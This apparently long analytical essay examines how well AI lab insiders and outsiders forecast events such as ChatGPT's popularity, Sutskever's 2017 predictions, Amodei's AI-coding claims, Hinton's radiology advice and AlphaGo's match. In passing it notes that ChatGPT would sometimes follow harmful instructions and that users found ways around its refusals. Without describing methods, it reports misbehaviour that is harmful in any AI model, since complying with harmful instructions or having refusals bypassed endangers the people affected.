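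OpenAI could have settled the matter, but Altman didn't want to advertise the growth. When Brockman tweeted in December that ChatGPT had reached two million users, Altman asked him to delete the tweet, according to Roose. The guesses in the pool were about the first week, so it is fairer to compare them with the one million than with either estimate for January, which makes them look absurd.

Even on that comparison, part of the error comes from how this kind of popularity grows. Suppose 1,000 people try a program in its first few hours, and the total then grows by a fixed percentage every six hours as they tell others. Five days contain twenty such periods, so the total is

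1,000 × (1 + g)^20

where g is the growth in each period. With g at 22%, the program has about 50,000 users after five days. With g at 41%, it has about a million. Someone who put the growth rate at roughly half its true value would therefore be twenty times too low on the total. These starting figures are invented, but they show why knowing a product well isn't enough to predict how many people will use it. The sensible response would have been to give a very wide range. OpenAI's employees seem to have been too sure of the low end, or they would not have laughed off a million.

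### What the builders said in March 2023

Three months after the launch, Heaven (2023) interviewed four people at OpenAI for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, in MIT Technology Review. All four said the reception had surprised them, though to different degrees. Schulman had expected ChatGPT to be intuitive and to gain a following, but not "this level of mainstream popularity". Liam Fedus, a scientist who worked on it, knew that many earlier general-purpose chatbots had failed, but said private tests had given the team confidence that people might enjoy this one. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, said that people who work on these models all the time forget how surprising they are to everyone else. Jan Leike, who led the alignment team, still couldn't explain why ChatGPT had spread as it did.

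The system's abilities surprised them much less. Schulman said it scored about the same on standard tests as the models OpenAI was already selling, and Leike pointed out that software developers had been able to use the same basic models for almost a year. These are recollections, but the launch announcement supports them. In it, OpenAI warned that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible nonsense, could change its answer when the user rephrased a question, was often too wordy, guessed what people meant when it should have asked, and would sometimes follow harmful instructions. Users and critics soon complained about its accuracy, its bias and the length of its answers, and found ways around its refusals, but OpenAI had already described the main faults correctly.

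The team misjudged some of ChatGPT's features. Fedus said that adding conversations to the training data had "a big positive impact", and his phrase "as it turned out" suggests that he hadn't known how big it would be. Schulman admitted that he had underestimated how much people would test the program's political views, and thought the team could have chosen its training data better. Both mistakes were partly about how the program comes across to its users.

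OpenAI benefited from saying it was surprised, because this helped it answer critics who thought the release was reckless. Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, noted that OpenAI was raising money at the time and that a cynic might link the launch to the fundraising. OpenAI said the timing was a coincidence.

The surprise was almost certainly real, because a company secretly expecting a hit would have prepared for one. Turley recalled running out of graphics chips and database connections, and Brockman said that even the login system became a bottleneck. Some of the more efficient software for running the model was still with the research teams, and engineers had to move it over after the launch. These problems would have been cheaper and less embarrassing to fix beforehand.

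The surprise also lasted longer than a day. On the 2025 podcast, Turley remembered thinking on the first day that the dashboard must be broken, and on the second that ChatGPT might be a local craze in Japan. On the third day he thought it was spreading everywhere but would die off, and by the fourth he thought it would change the world. The podcast's host, Andrew Mayne, remembered Altman telling the Christmas party, several weeks after the launch, that the excitement would die down. Turley's account has probably become neater with retelling, but the two stories suggest that the staff kept expecting the growth to stop even as they watched it.

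### What the early testers showed

The team let outsiders try ChatGPT before the launch, but its members remember the results differently. Schulman told Heaven that testers had positive impressions over a few months. Brockman told Kahn that testers hadn't embraced it as OpenAI had hoped, because they didn't know what to talk to it about. In the 2026 interview he added that there had been about 200 testers and that OpenAI had to pay them. For a while OpenAI tried to build chatbots for experts in particular fields instead, but it lacked the right data. Brockman described the public release as almost a last resort.

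The Verge gives the only figure for how much people used the prototype, which the team shared with about 50 friends and relatives. Turley emailed each of them every day to ask about it, and Fedus recalled that about 10% used it daily. Christina Kim, another researcher, said two company founders in the group talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day.

These accounts conflict less than they first seem to. Testers can like a program without opening it very often, and OpenAI may have had two groups of testers, friends and paid testers. Brockman said that anyone close to the details could see signs of demand, though they weren't apparent from further away, and Schulman and Fedus were closer to the details.

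The test was too small to settle much. Ten per cent of 50 people is five people, which is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 22%. Friends who got a daily email from the product's manager may also have used it out of politeness. The larger problem was that the test could only show whether people kept coming back. The number of users in the first week depends on how many people hear about a program and what share of them try it, and the test couldn't measure either because OpenAI had chosen the testers and asked them to try it. The team later took the 10% as a sign that ChatGPT had staying power. They could reasonably have concluded that before the launch, but it would not have given them reason to expect a million people by the first Monday.

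### Which explanations hold up

Some of the usual explanations are about why the public liked ChatGPT, and others are about why its makers didn't expect that, so the two kinds need different evidence.

Cost clearly mattered to the public. OpenAI charged nothing for ChatGPT during the preview, and some early users on Reddit were shocked that it was free. Later figures suggest how many users OpenAI would have lost by charging. In February 2026 it had more than 50 million paying subscribers among more than 900 million weekly users, according to 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT user base surges 350% in 18 months*. So about 94% of users had no paid subscription, although the free version was by then much better than in 2022. But being free doesn't make a chatbot popular. Meta's BlenderBot had flopped a few months earlier, and Meta withdrew Galactica, its language model for scientific writing, after three days.

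BlenderBot is also evidence against the idea that people simply wanted a chat window, because it had one. OpenAI itself showed a chatbot at a Microsoft conference earlier in 2022, and hardly anyone noticed. On the other hand, the models that OpenAI sold to developers had most of ChatGPT's abilities but never reached a mass audience. The most likely explanation is that people wanted a combination: a capable model that they could use for free by typing an ordinary question. Before ChatGPT, nobody had offered the general public all of that without heavy restrictions.

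OpenAI could have measured some of this in advance. It could have had people compare two models' responses, as it had for InstructGPT, to find out what the conversational data added. To test the chat format, it could have given ChatGPT to one group of strangers and GPT-3.5 with a plain text box to another, then counted how many in each group came back a week later without a reminder. If 10% of one group and 20% of the other returned, about 200 people in each group would have been enough to detect the difference four times out of five. That is only about twice the number of testers Brockman says the company was already paying. The standard tests OpenAI ran measured what the model could do, so they missed the improvement in how easily people could get it to do those things.

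A private test could not have measured how many people would post their conversations online, because a company can only observe sharing by allowing it. Schulman remembered his Twitter feed filling with screenshots in the days after the release. This sharing drives the growth rate in the earlier calculation. A public release in one small country might have shown it, but that release might just as easily have spread to everyone else within days.

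The most common explanation for the staff's mistake is that they had got used to the technology. Roose reported this in February 2023, and Agarwal, Chen and Brockman have all said something similar. It probably explains a good deal, because someone who works with GPT-4 every day would find it hard to imagine using GPT-3.5 for the first time. In 2024 Fedus still remembered that ChatGPT "couldn't even do arithmetic", but this mattered little to people who wanted a poem or a cover letter.

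But habit can't be the whole explanation, because people who were new to the model didn't love it in tests. Most of Turley's 50 testers did not use it every day, and Brockman remembered a lukewarm response. OpenAI's staff also had sensible reasons for doubt, since nearly every chatbot they could compare it with had failed. One encouraging precedent was DALL-E 2, OpenAI's program for making pictures from descriptions, which had been a hit with consumers that summer. An employee who gave it as much weight as BlenderBot and Galactica might have guessed higher, but none of the published accounts mentions anyone making that comparison.

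### Hurrying to beat a rival

ChatGPT's popularity was only partly a surprise. On launch day Altman called it an "early demo of what's possible" and wrote that, until people could connect their brains to computers, "language interfaces are probably the next best thing". These remarks, which The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* recorded at the time, are evidence that he expected people to use computers mainly by talking to them one day. But he gave no date, and a chief executive advertising a new product would say something like this anyway. In January 2023 he was more specific, saying he would have expected "one order of magnitude less of everything". If he meant users, that would be about 100,000 in the first five days, the same as the highest guess in the betting pool.

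OpenAI's hurry is also evidence that its leaders thought chatbots would matter. Roose's sources said some executives feared a rival would release a chatbot before GPT-4 was ready. Four people told Reuters, in a June 2026 report republished by Inside Retail, that OpenAI had been considering releasing a chat-based assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023, until Altman heard a rumour in mid-November that Anthropic was building one. He then told staff to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible. The Verge's interviewees gave a milder explanation, saying that Schulman and Altman thought it was important to put AI in people's hands early.

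Both motives could have been at work, along with Brockman's wish to test the servers. The fear of a rival is well supported, because Roose reported it within ten weeks of the launch, before anyone had much time to revise their accounts. That fear is consistent with the low bets, because OpenAI cared about its standing with researchers, investors and the developers who bought its models. It could have badly wanted to reach even 50,000 such people before a rival did, and a rushed release took little extra work because the model already existed. The hurry therefore shows that Altman expected chatbots to be important to the industry, but not that he expected a mass audience for this one.

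### Anthropic's unreleased assistant

Anthropic had a chatbot, the first version of Claude. Perrigo writes in *Inside Anthropic*, a TIME profile of the company, that it finished training in the summer of 2022 and that the team were in awe of it. Reuters puts the training in early 2022, but the two reports may refer to different stages. Dario Amodei, who by then ran Anthropic, decided not to release it. NDTV quotes him as saying on a podcast in early 2026 that the company "could see the power of the models" and worried that a release would start an arms race, leaving too little time to make such systems safe. Anthropic launched Claude a few months after ChatGPT.

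If Amodei remembers his reasons correctly, he came closer than anyone at OpenAI to foreseeing how much ChatGPT would matter, because he would not have feared an arms race over a program he expected to attract only 50,000 people. His prediction about competitors was also good, since Google declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's release and hurried out its own chatbot. Holding Claude back was also a sacrifice, since Anthropic was little known, with about 50 employees, and Perrigo says Amodei knew that Claude could bring it fame and fortune.

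Still, the delay could make sense even if a large reaction was unlikely, so Amodei may have thought that the chatbot would probably attract little attention. He also had reasons to tell the story this way in 2026, when Anthropic was competing with OpenAI and presenting itself as the more careful company. A memo from the summer of 2022 that mentioned the public's likely reaction would be much stronger evidence. Without one, the delay shows that Anthropic took the possibility of a large reaction seriously several months before it happened. Judging from the Reuters account, the delay didn't prevent the race, because a rumour about the unreleased chatbot was enough to make OpenAI act.

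### The billion-user target

OpenAI's forecasting errors became smaller after the launch, when it had real figures to work from. In documents that Kahn saw in January 2023, OpenAI forecast revenue of $200 million for that year and more than $1 billion for 2024, with ChatGPT drawing in customers. The 2024 forecast was still too low, as The Verge was describing ChatGPT as a $4 billion business by the end of that year.

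OpenAI later made the opposite mistake and overestimated ChatGPT's growth. It had hoped to reach one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 but was only approaching that number in late July 2026, The Information reported, citing figures the company had shared internally. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* repeats two of The Information's reasons for the delay. Growth slowed in the autumn of 2025 after users reacted badly to a new model, GPT-5, and competition increased, particularly from Google's Gemini.

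ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users in December 2024. It needed to grow by about 10% a month to reach the target of a billion by the end of 2025, but it grew by about 6%. In February 2026, two months after the deadline, it had 900 million, still 10% short. In the first week of December 2022, by contrast, the most optimistic guess in the betting pool was too low by a factor of ten.

The comparison makes OpenAI's forecasting look a little better than it was. A company may set a target to push its staff without quite expecting to meet it, and The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) describes the date as something OpenAI wanted. Extending a growth curve with three years of data is also much easier than guessing how one will begin. By 2025 OpenAI knew how quickly people joined and how often they came back, but it could still misjudge the effect of an unpopular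 update and a stronger competitor.

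## What did insiders expect that did not happen?

In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief researcher, told Elon Musk that robotics should be "completely solved" within three years. Nobody has solved it yet. Insiders made other confident forecasts that came true late or not at all, and their successes in the five cases are weak evidence of foresight until these misses are counted too.

### Hits and false alarms

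People who always predict success are sometimes right, so insiders show foresight only if they predict success more often for projects that succeed than for projects that fail. In an invented example, two labs each run 40 projects, and 8 succeed at each lab.

| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes that insiders had predicted | 6 of 8 (75%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Failures for which they had predicted success | 24 of 32 (75%) | 4 of 32 (12.5%) |
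| Predictions of success that came true | 6 of 30 (20%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |

A historian who interviewed only the people behind the successes would find the two labs equally far-sighted. But at Lab A a project that insiders believed in had a 20% chance of success, the same as any other project, so their belief was worthless as evidence. The general rule is

odds after the prediction = odds before × (hit rate / false-alarm rate)

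At Lab B the odds go from 1:4 to 6:4, because 75% is six times 12.5%.

Nobody can fill in this table for a real lab, because labs rarely publish their failed predictions, and published lists of misses leave out the predictions that came true. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) has 44 entries from 30 people, and six of the entries are Musk's. Someone with two wrong predictions and a hundred right ones would look no better on it than someone with two wrong and none right. The State of AI Report, an annual survey of the field written outside the labs, grades all its own forecasts. It counts 33 of the 69 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong.

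OpenAI's early correspondence is the nearest thing to such a record from inside a lab. Much of it became public because Musk, a co-founder, sued the company and the case went to trial in April 2026. Both sides chose documents to win an argument about money and control, so they had little reason to select emails by how good the forecasts in them were.

### The email of July 2017

Sutskever wrote to Musk and Greg Brockman on 12 July 2017, a month after the transformer paper appeared. OpenAI (2024) published the email, with some passages blacked out. In one sentence, Sutskever listed what AI should achieve "within the next three years", or by July 2020.

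| Forecast | In July 2020 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Robotics "completely solved" | No | Still not true in December 2026 |
| AI solves "a long-standing unproven theorem" | No | True by October 2026 at the latest |
| AIs consistently win programming competitions | No | Roughly true from late 2025 |
| "Convincing chatbots" | Partly | Clearly true from November 2022 |
| No AI passes the Turing test | Yes | |

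Sutskever's forecast about a theorem is hard to score because a conventional program had already proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, in 1996. He presumably meant a system that learns, and no such system had done anything comparable by 2020. In October 2026 OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991. That proof satisfies any reading of the forecast, though smaller results may have satisfied it sooner.

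In July 2025, a human beat OpenAI's entry at one programming contest final. That September, an OpenAI system solved all twelve problems from the world finals of the main university contest, one more than the best human team. So "consistently" was not true until the end of 2025 at the earliest.

The chatbot forecast was the most accurate. By July 2020 Google had built Meena, and users could get GPT-3 to hold a conversation, but the public had nothing like ChatGPT until November 2022. Sutskever was also right that no chatbot would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging text.

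He had allowed three years for each item. Chatbots took about 5.4 years, programming contests 8.2 and the theorem at most 9.3, or about 1.8, 2.7 and 3 times as long as he predicted. Paul Christiano's timetable for using human feedback on language models was also too short, by a factor of about 2.5. These factors come only from predictions that eventually came true, so they don't show that insiders' timelines are generally usable after multiplying by two or three. We can't yet calculate a factor for robotics. In 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* still described capable robots as something that might follow once AI can design its own successors.

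### Hardware, and the $10 billion estimate

Sutskever was optimistic because he expected chips for deep learning to become ten times faster every year for four or five years, or 10,000 to 100,000 times faster overall. By Nvidia's specifications, its leading chip of 2016, the P100, did about 21 trillion operations a second at the precision commonly used for neural networks, and the H100 of 2022 did about 990 trillion. That is a gain of about 47 times in six years, compared with the gain of at least 10,000 times that Sutskever expected in five years or less.

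The same email said that OpenAI had "reason to believe" it could ultimately build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at nearly everything, with less than $10 billion in hardware. It doesn't explain how he arrived at this figure. If he was assuming that chips would become 10,000 times faster at the same price, the smaller speed-up that actually happened would raise the estimate to about $2 trillion. But the estimate has no deadline, and people don't agree on what counts as AGI, so nobody can judge whether it was right.

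The $10 billion figure was at least a better guide to spending than the reaction to it. According to Brockman's notes from November 2017, which appear in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Musk said donors who saw the figure would "run to the hills". By March 2025, Dario Amodei was saying in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025) that the cost of training a single model was approaching $10 billion.

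Sutskever also came to believe in compute later than people usually think. In February 2016 he told Musk that AI lacked "key ideas" and that big computing clusters were worth having but "play a less important role" than talented people. Sixteen months later he wrote that 95% of progress came from the ability to run big experiments quickly. He seems to have changed his mind as researchers learned to run a single experiment on hundreds of chips.

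### One month, six months, seven weeks

Sutskever's fortnightly updates to Musk contain shorter-term forecasts, which are easier to score. On 12 June 2017 he wrote that OpenAI would solve the one-against-one version of the video game Dota 2 in a month. OpenAI's system beat the world's best players on 11 August, a month later than he predicted.

In the same update he promised that within six months a robotic hand would solve a Rubik's cube, spin a pen or rotate a pair of balls in its palm. He expected to use an algorithm called HER, which learns from a failed attempt by treating the result as if it had been the goal. A year after the deadline, Sam Altman was still telling Musk that demonstrations of all three were on the way. OpenAI showed the hand solving a cube in October 2019, 28 months after the update. OpenAI had used a different algorithm, and the hand solved the hardest scrambles only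 about one time in five.

The boldest forecast came at the end of the July email: "We will completely solve the problem of adversarial examples by the end of August." Adversarial examples are images altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a neural network misidentify them. The problem was not solved in those seven weeks, and researchers were still breaking new defences years later. Early success probably misled Sutskever, because his own colleagues' defence had just begun to work on a standard set of images.

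Brockman was overconfident about safety too. In January 2018 he told Musk that OpenAI was on course to solve it, "at least in broad strokes", within three years. It is hard to argue that this happened, even in broad strokes, since in 2026 Anthropic still listed how, or whether, anyone would solve the alignment problem among the things it was least certain about.

Some people close to OpenAI were too pessimistic about it in 2018, though their forecasts were conditional. In January Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, wrote that its existing funding model couldn't reach the scale needed to compete, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). In December Musk, who had left the board that February, put its chance of being relevant beside Google at "0%. Not 1%" unless it dramatically changed its execution and resources. OpenAI set up a profit-making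 arm three months later and took Microsoft's first billion dollars that summer, so neither forecast was a plain miss.

### The expected route

In 2017 OpenAI's leaders expected to reach AGI mainly through games. Sutskever, in an email, called self-play, which had helped to train AlphaGo, "a key path to AGI". In July he predicted that researchers would find the right algorithm by experimenting in a "competitive multiagent simulation". Brockman wrote in January 2018 that the same route was credible and that Dota and AlphaGo had already validated it. In the visible parts of these emails, neither of them mentions predicting text as a route to anything.

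OpenAI had already tried a broader version of this idea. Universe, which it released in December 2016, let a program operate games and websites as a person does, by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. OpenAI hoped that a program trained on many of them would learn a new one quickly. By June 2017 Sutskever was saying of this kind of rapid learning that "we're not where we want to be", and OpenAI later replaced Universe with a simpler collection of old video games. Programs that can use ordinary websites arrived about eight years later, built on language models.

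In November 2017 Brockman hypothesized that the next two demonstrations, the robot hand and full five-against-five Dota, would transform fundraising: "after robot hand and 5v5, totally diff world". The Dota program beat the world champions in April 2019, although with a restricted choice of characters. Microsoft invested that summer, but Kevin Scott had been worried about language models, not games. OpenAI had closed its robotics team by 2021.

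As late as December 2018, Altman began an update with plans for Dota and the robot hand. He then wrote that OpenAI was "making fast progress on language" and that he hoped for short stories and a good dialogue bot in the next year. GPT-2 was writing passable stories two months later, but the dialogue bot took four years.

The games did not produce the result promised in the emails, but they were still useful, since OpenAI trained both its Dota program and InstructGPT with the same reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO.

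### Hinton and the radiologists

The best-known failed forecast about deep learning came from Geoffrey Hinton, who built AlexNet with his students, including Sutskever. He worked part-time at Google but was not building a radiology product, so his expertise was in deep learning rather than radiology. In 2016 he said at a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. According to The New Republic, he called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then added, "It might be 10 years".

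Gans, an economist who was in the room, recalls that neither of the other two AI researchers on stage objected. He separates Hinton's prediction about what AI would do from his advice about training radiologists. The advice was clearly bad. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that the average American radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. A doctor writing in The New Republic knew people who had chosen other careers because of predictions like Hinton's.

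However, full employment doesn't show that the prediction about AI was wrong. Suppose reading scans takes 40% of radiologists' time and a program takes over all of it. Each scan then takes 60% as much of their time, and if hospitals respond by ordering two thirds more scans, they need as many radiologists as before. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, contrasts the prediction with a shortage of about 600 radiologic technologists in the San Francisco area. That is even weaker evidence, because technologists take the images and radiologists interpret them.

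In May 2025 Hinton said he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, and he now expected AI and radiologists to read most scans together. But the narrower claim doesn't justify his 2016 advice that hospitals stop training radiologists, which makes sense only if AI can do most of the job.

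*Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, from AI as Normal Technology, argues that deep-learning researchers tend to dismiss specialists who say a problem is different because they spent decades proving sceptics wrong. It adds that they often know only the visible part of another profession's work. This explanation fits Hinton well. He had been right about neural networks when most of his field was wrong, which gave him good reason to be confident about images but almost no reason to be confident about hospitals.

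### Amodei and 90% of the code

On 10 March 2025, Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that he thought AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it. The six months ended on 10 September 2025. The second forecast is hard to prove wrong because he said "may".

He didn't say whose code he meant. If he meant everyone's, he was badly wrong. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026, who reported that AI agents had written about 47% of their code without help. Even that figure may be a little high, because the averages for agent-written, AI-assisted and manual code add up to 112%. Google, which uses AI more than most companies, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of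 its new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

If he meant Anthropic's own code, the answer depends on what counts as code. About seven months after he made the claim, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined it. Its author, who had talked to Anthropic employees, estimated that AI wrote about half the lines the company merged into its shared code, and about 90% on a minority of teams. Counting throwaway scripts would bring the company-wide figure closer to 90%.

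Staff repeatedly claimed that AI wrote a larger share of Anthropic's code than the official figure showed. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads work on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, said that "pretty much 100%" of the company's code was AI-generated (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's own figure for May 2026 was more than 80% of merged code. It calls this figure conservative, because its tracking misses some of Claude's work and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools. It also says that leaders who cite 90% or more are including scripts and experiments.

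On the usual measure, Amodei missed his date, even for his own company. He was right that AI would write more of the code, and he was closer on speed than the miss suggests. Before February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's merged code. A prediction in March 2025 that the share would reach 30% within about a year would have sounded more sensible but been much less accurate.

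Redwood's author also worked out how much the miss should count. "Three to six months" suggests that Amodei gave the event about a 65% chance of happening within six months, and so a 35% chance of not happening. Suppose a sceptic had put the second figure at 75%. One can score the sceptic's advantage in bits, where one bit means having given the actual outcome twice the probability:

log₂(0.75 / 0.35) ≈ 1.1 bits

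That is a modest penalty. A forecaster who had been 99% sure would have lost to the same sceptic by more than six bits.

Redwood Research objected more strongly to what Amodei said afterwards. In an interview that autumn, he said the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When the host asked whether AI wrote 90% of all the company's code, he replied that it did on many teams, "not uniformly". News stories repeated the first answer. Redwood's author also had a stake in the scoring, having expected the forecast to fail, but the criticism is fair because a lab leader who marks his own forecasts this generously makes his record look better than it is.

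At Davos in January 2026, Amodei predicted that AI might do most or all of software engineers' work within six to twelve months, a period that ends in January 2027. His forecast in the March 2025 talk was more useful because it included a probability. He was 70 or 80 percent confident that in two, three or perhaps four years AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields and do any job a person can do remotely. That forecast comes due between March 2027 and March 2029.

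### Failed bets and failed forecasts

A defender of the labs could reply that most research is supposed to fail. A lab can sensibly fund projects it expects to fail, so abandoned projects don't show that anyone forecast badly. This is a good defence of Universe and the robot hand as investments. OpenAI could be wrong about games and still succeed because it was also letting Alec Radford work on language.

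Calling the failures long shots is a poor defence of the emails, because Sutskever didn't describe them that way. He wrote "we will" about the robot hand and about adversarial examples, and gave dates. This defence also doesn't help the case for insider foresight. If OpenAI succeeded by spreading its bets, it didn't need to know which one would pay off, so its leaders can't fairly count the successes as predictions while excusing the failures as long shots.

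Sutskever may have meant some of his forecasts as targets. He was writing to a funder who, by his own account, had supplied about 70% of OpenAI's cash, and the July email asked for an increase from 600 graphics chips to 5,000. "Should" can also express a goal. But if these are reasons to discount "robotics should be completely solved", they are also reasons to discount his forecast of convincing chatbots, which he made in the same sentence.

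His misses on the three-year list are also weaker evidence of overconfidence than their number suggests. The four predictions weren't independent, because he expected all of them to benefit from the same rapid improvement in chips, and much of the list may have failed because that one expectation was wrong. If they had been independent, each with an 80% chance, the chance that no more than one would come true on time would have been under 3%, which would make him look wildly overconfident.

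## Did people outside the labs forecast any better?

People outside the labs mostly forecast worse, but how much worse depended on what the labs had kept private. Before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, almost no top Go player expected the program to win, and only DeepMind could test how much it had improved since October 2015. OpenAI published GPT-3's results, and at least one outsider grasped their importance from public evidence. Surveys and forecasting tournaments allow a broader comparison, because many people answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcomes. In most of those held since 2022, outside forecasters underestimated how fast AI would progress in language and mathematics.

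### Go, always ten years away

In 2007 Feng-Hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, thought that a machine might beat the best Go players in about ten years. In 2014 Alan Levinovitz of Wired asked Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading Go program Crazy Stone, when a machine would win without a handicap (extra stones at the start). "I think maybe ten years," Coulom said, though he added that he didn't like to make predictions.

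AlphaGo beat Fan Hui on equal terms about a year and a half later. Hsu's date was nearly right, while Coulom's was far too late, even though he had seven more years of evidence. But Hsu was probably lucky, because he favoured the kind of search that chess programs use and doubted that Monte Carlo methods, which AlphaGo relied on, would play a significant role.

Jonathan Schaeffer and two other researchers who had built Go programs at the University of Alberta were more hopeful about Monte Carlo search. In IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*, from July 2014, they predicted that the method would eventually match the best humans if programmers added "a dash of knowledge" about the game. They thought programs should skip evaluating positions altogether, whereas AlphaGo owed part of its strength to a network that had learned to evaluate them. Schaeffer thought a computer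 could plausibly beat the top players soon, though ten years earlier he had thought it wouldn't happen in his lifetime. "Soon" is too vague to score, but it was closer to what happened than the forecast of "maybe ten years".

### What the professionals didn't know

By early 2016, professional Go players could study AlphaGo's games against Fan Hui. *Artificial Intelligence versus Lee Sedol* (2016), a blog post that collected predictions of the match, quotes Ke Jie and Lee Changho as expecting Lee Sedol to win. Kang Dongyoon thought AlphaGo would win some games but lose the match, though he said he would have feared the result in Lee Sedol's place. In nearly all the polls on the evening before the first game, 75% to 85% of voters backed Lee Sedol. The polls measured how many voters favored him, not how confident they were, since he would have received every vote even if each voter had put his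 chance at only 51%.

Coulom had a technical reason for doubting AlphaGo. He expected it to misjudge positions in which fights on opposite sides of the board affected each other, because its network could not carry information all the way across. A layer that looks at patches of 5 by 5 points carries information two points in each direction, and a 3 by 3 layer carries it one point. AlphaGo's network had one 5 by 5 layer and eleven 3 by 3 layers, so information could travel 2 + 11 = 13 points on a board 19 points wide. The arithmetic is right, but AlphaGo won anyway, perhaps because its search could play out such fights.

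Yoo Chang-hyuk, the head coach of the Korean team, identified what the professionals were missing. He said that Lee would win easily if AlphaGo still played as it had against Fan Hui, but that he wasn't sure how much it had improved since. Lee had considered this too, but he underestimated how fast the program could improve. He expected to win 5–0 or at worst 4–1, and said of the updates DeepMind must have made in four or five months, "that isn't enough time to challenge me."

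The day before the match, Lee Sedol heard how AlphaGo worked and became less confident, which brought his forecast slightly closer to the result. He told reporters that a clean sweep now looked unlikely, though he still expected to win, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Lee still sure of beating AlphaGo*. *Go master*, Youkyung Lee's (2016) Associated Press report on the same press conference, quotes him as admitting that he could lose if he made human mistakes.

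A calculation with the Elo formula suggests that a figure for the program's improvement would have been far more useful to him. The professionals who gave the October program a 5 to 10% chance in each game against Lee were in effect rating it about 440 points below him. At 7.5% a game, it would win a best-of-five match 0.4% of the time. DeepMind later rated the March version 595 points above the October one. Adding that gain to the professionals' estimate puts AlphaGo about 160 points above Lee, with a 71% chance of winning each game and an 85% chance of winning the match. DeepMind had no figure this reliable before the match, but even a rough one would have reversed most outside forecasts.

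In *Human vs Machine*, published by CNRS News just before the match, outside researchers Marie-Liesse Cauwet and Olivier Teytaud wrote that a player like Lee would have comfortably beaten the October version of AlphaGo. They reported that DeepMind's engineers agreed but said the current program was much more powerful. Only DeepMind could test that claim, so Cauwet and Teytaud concluded that its optimistic prediction could prove reliable. Theirs was one of the best outside forecasts of the match, and it relied on DeepMind's own assessment.

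### How outsiders received GPT-3

Anyone could read the GPT-3 paper when it appeared in May 2020. By Gwern's account, researchers showed remarkably little interest, and much of the limited public discussion was dismissive. Gwern used the published results to argue that they were badly wrong. GPT-3 had kept to the expected scaling curve and learned to pick up tasks from examples. Its design was simple and dated, and its cost was small for a government or a large company, so other organisations could build much bigger and better models. Gwern expected these to gain further abilities.

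Gwern's argument was sound, although one of its figures was wrong, and the main conclusion didn't depend on that figure. Gwern wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73. But the first number is in bits (base-2 logarithms), and the second uses natural logarithms. In natural logarithms, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the drop was about 25%.

Nor had Gwern predicted GPT-3. The essay admits to surprise at how well scaling had worked, and its answer to whether anyone had predicted the result quantitatively is "Not that I know of." Gwern also thought it unlikely that GPT-3 would change many organisations' research plans, let alone start an arms race. DeepMind and Google both went on to build larger models within two years. In the terms used for the insiders, Gwern foresaw GPT-3's technical significance once it existed, but had not foreseen its capability and underestimated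 how rivals would respond. (Gwern also revised the essay later, so not every sentence in it dates from May 2020.)

By July, people with early access were posting demonstrations, and there was plenty of excitement. In Page Street Labs' *GPT-3 and A Typology of Hype*, the language researcher Delip Rao admitted joining the many colleagues who used the word "hype" to contain expectations. On reflection, Rao thought dismissing GPT-3 was a mistake, because its few-shot learning seemed different in kind from that of earlier models. Rao had not applied for access, and so was also judging from the outside.

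Rao suggested that experts could miss such a change because their past work limited what they noticed. Someone who had spent years on language models might see GPT-3 as "just another language model". Rao had made a similar mistake after AlexNet's win in 2012. He thought it was an extension of existing methods and didn't change course until 2013 or 2014. Rao was more cautious about GPT-3's effects, and offered to bet that human programmers would still be answering each other's questions on the website Stack Overflow "for several years to come". The bet had no end date, so it can't be scored precisely.

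Private information therefore mattered much less for judging GPT-3 than for predicting the match in Seoul. OpenAI's staff had seen the results earlier, but once the paper was out, Gwern and the researchers who dismissed it had the same evidence. Gwern was more willing to believe that the trend would continue. Gwern's success doesn't show that outsiders in general judged well, since many people commented on GPT-3 in 2020 and this essay became famous because it turned out to be right. Interviews with project leaders have the same selection problem, because the people interviewed are those whose projects succeeded.

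### What 352 researchers expected in 2016

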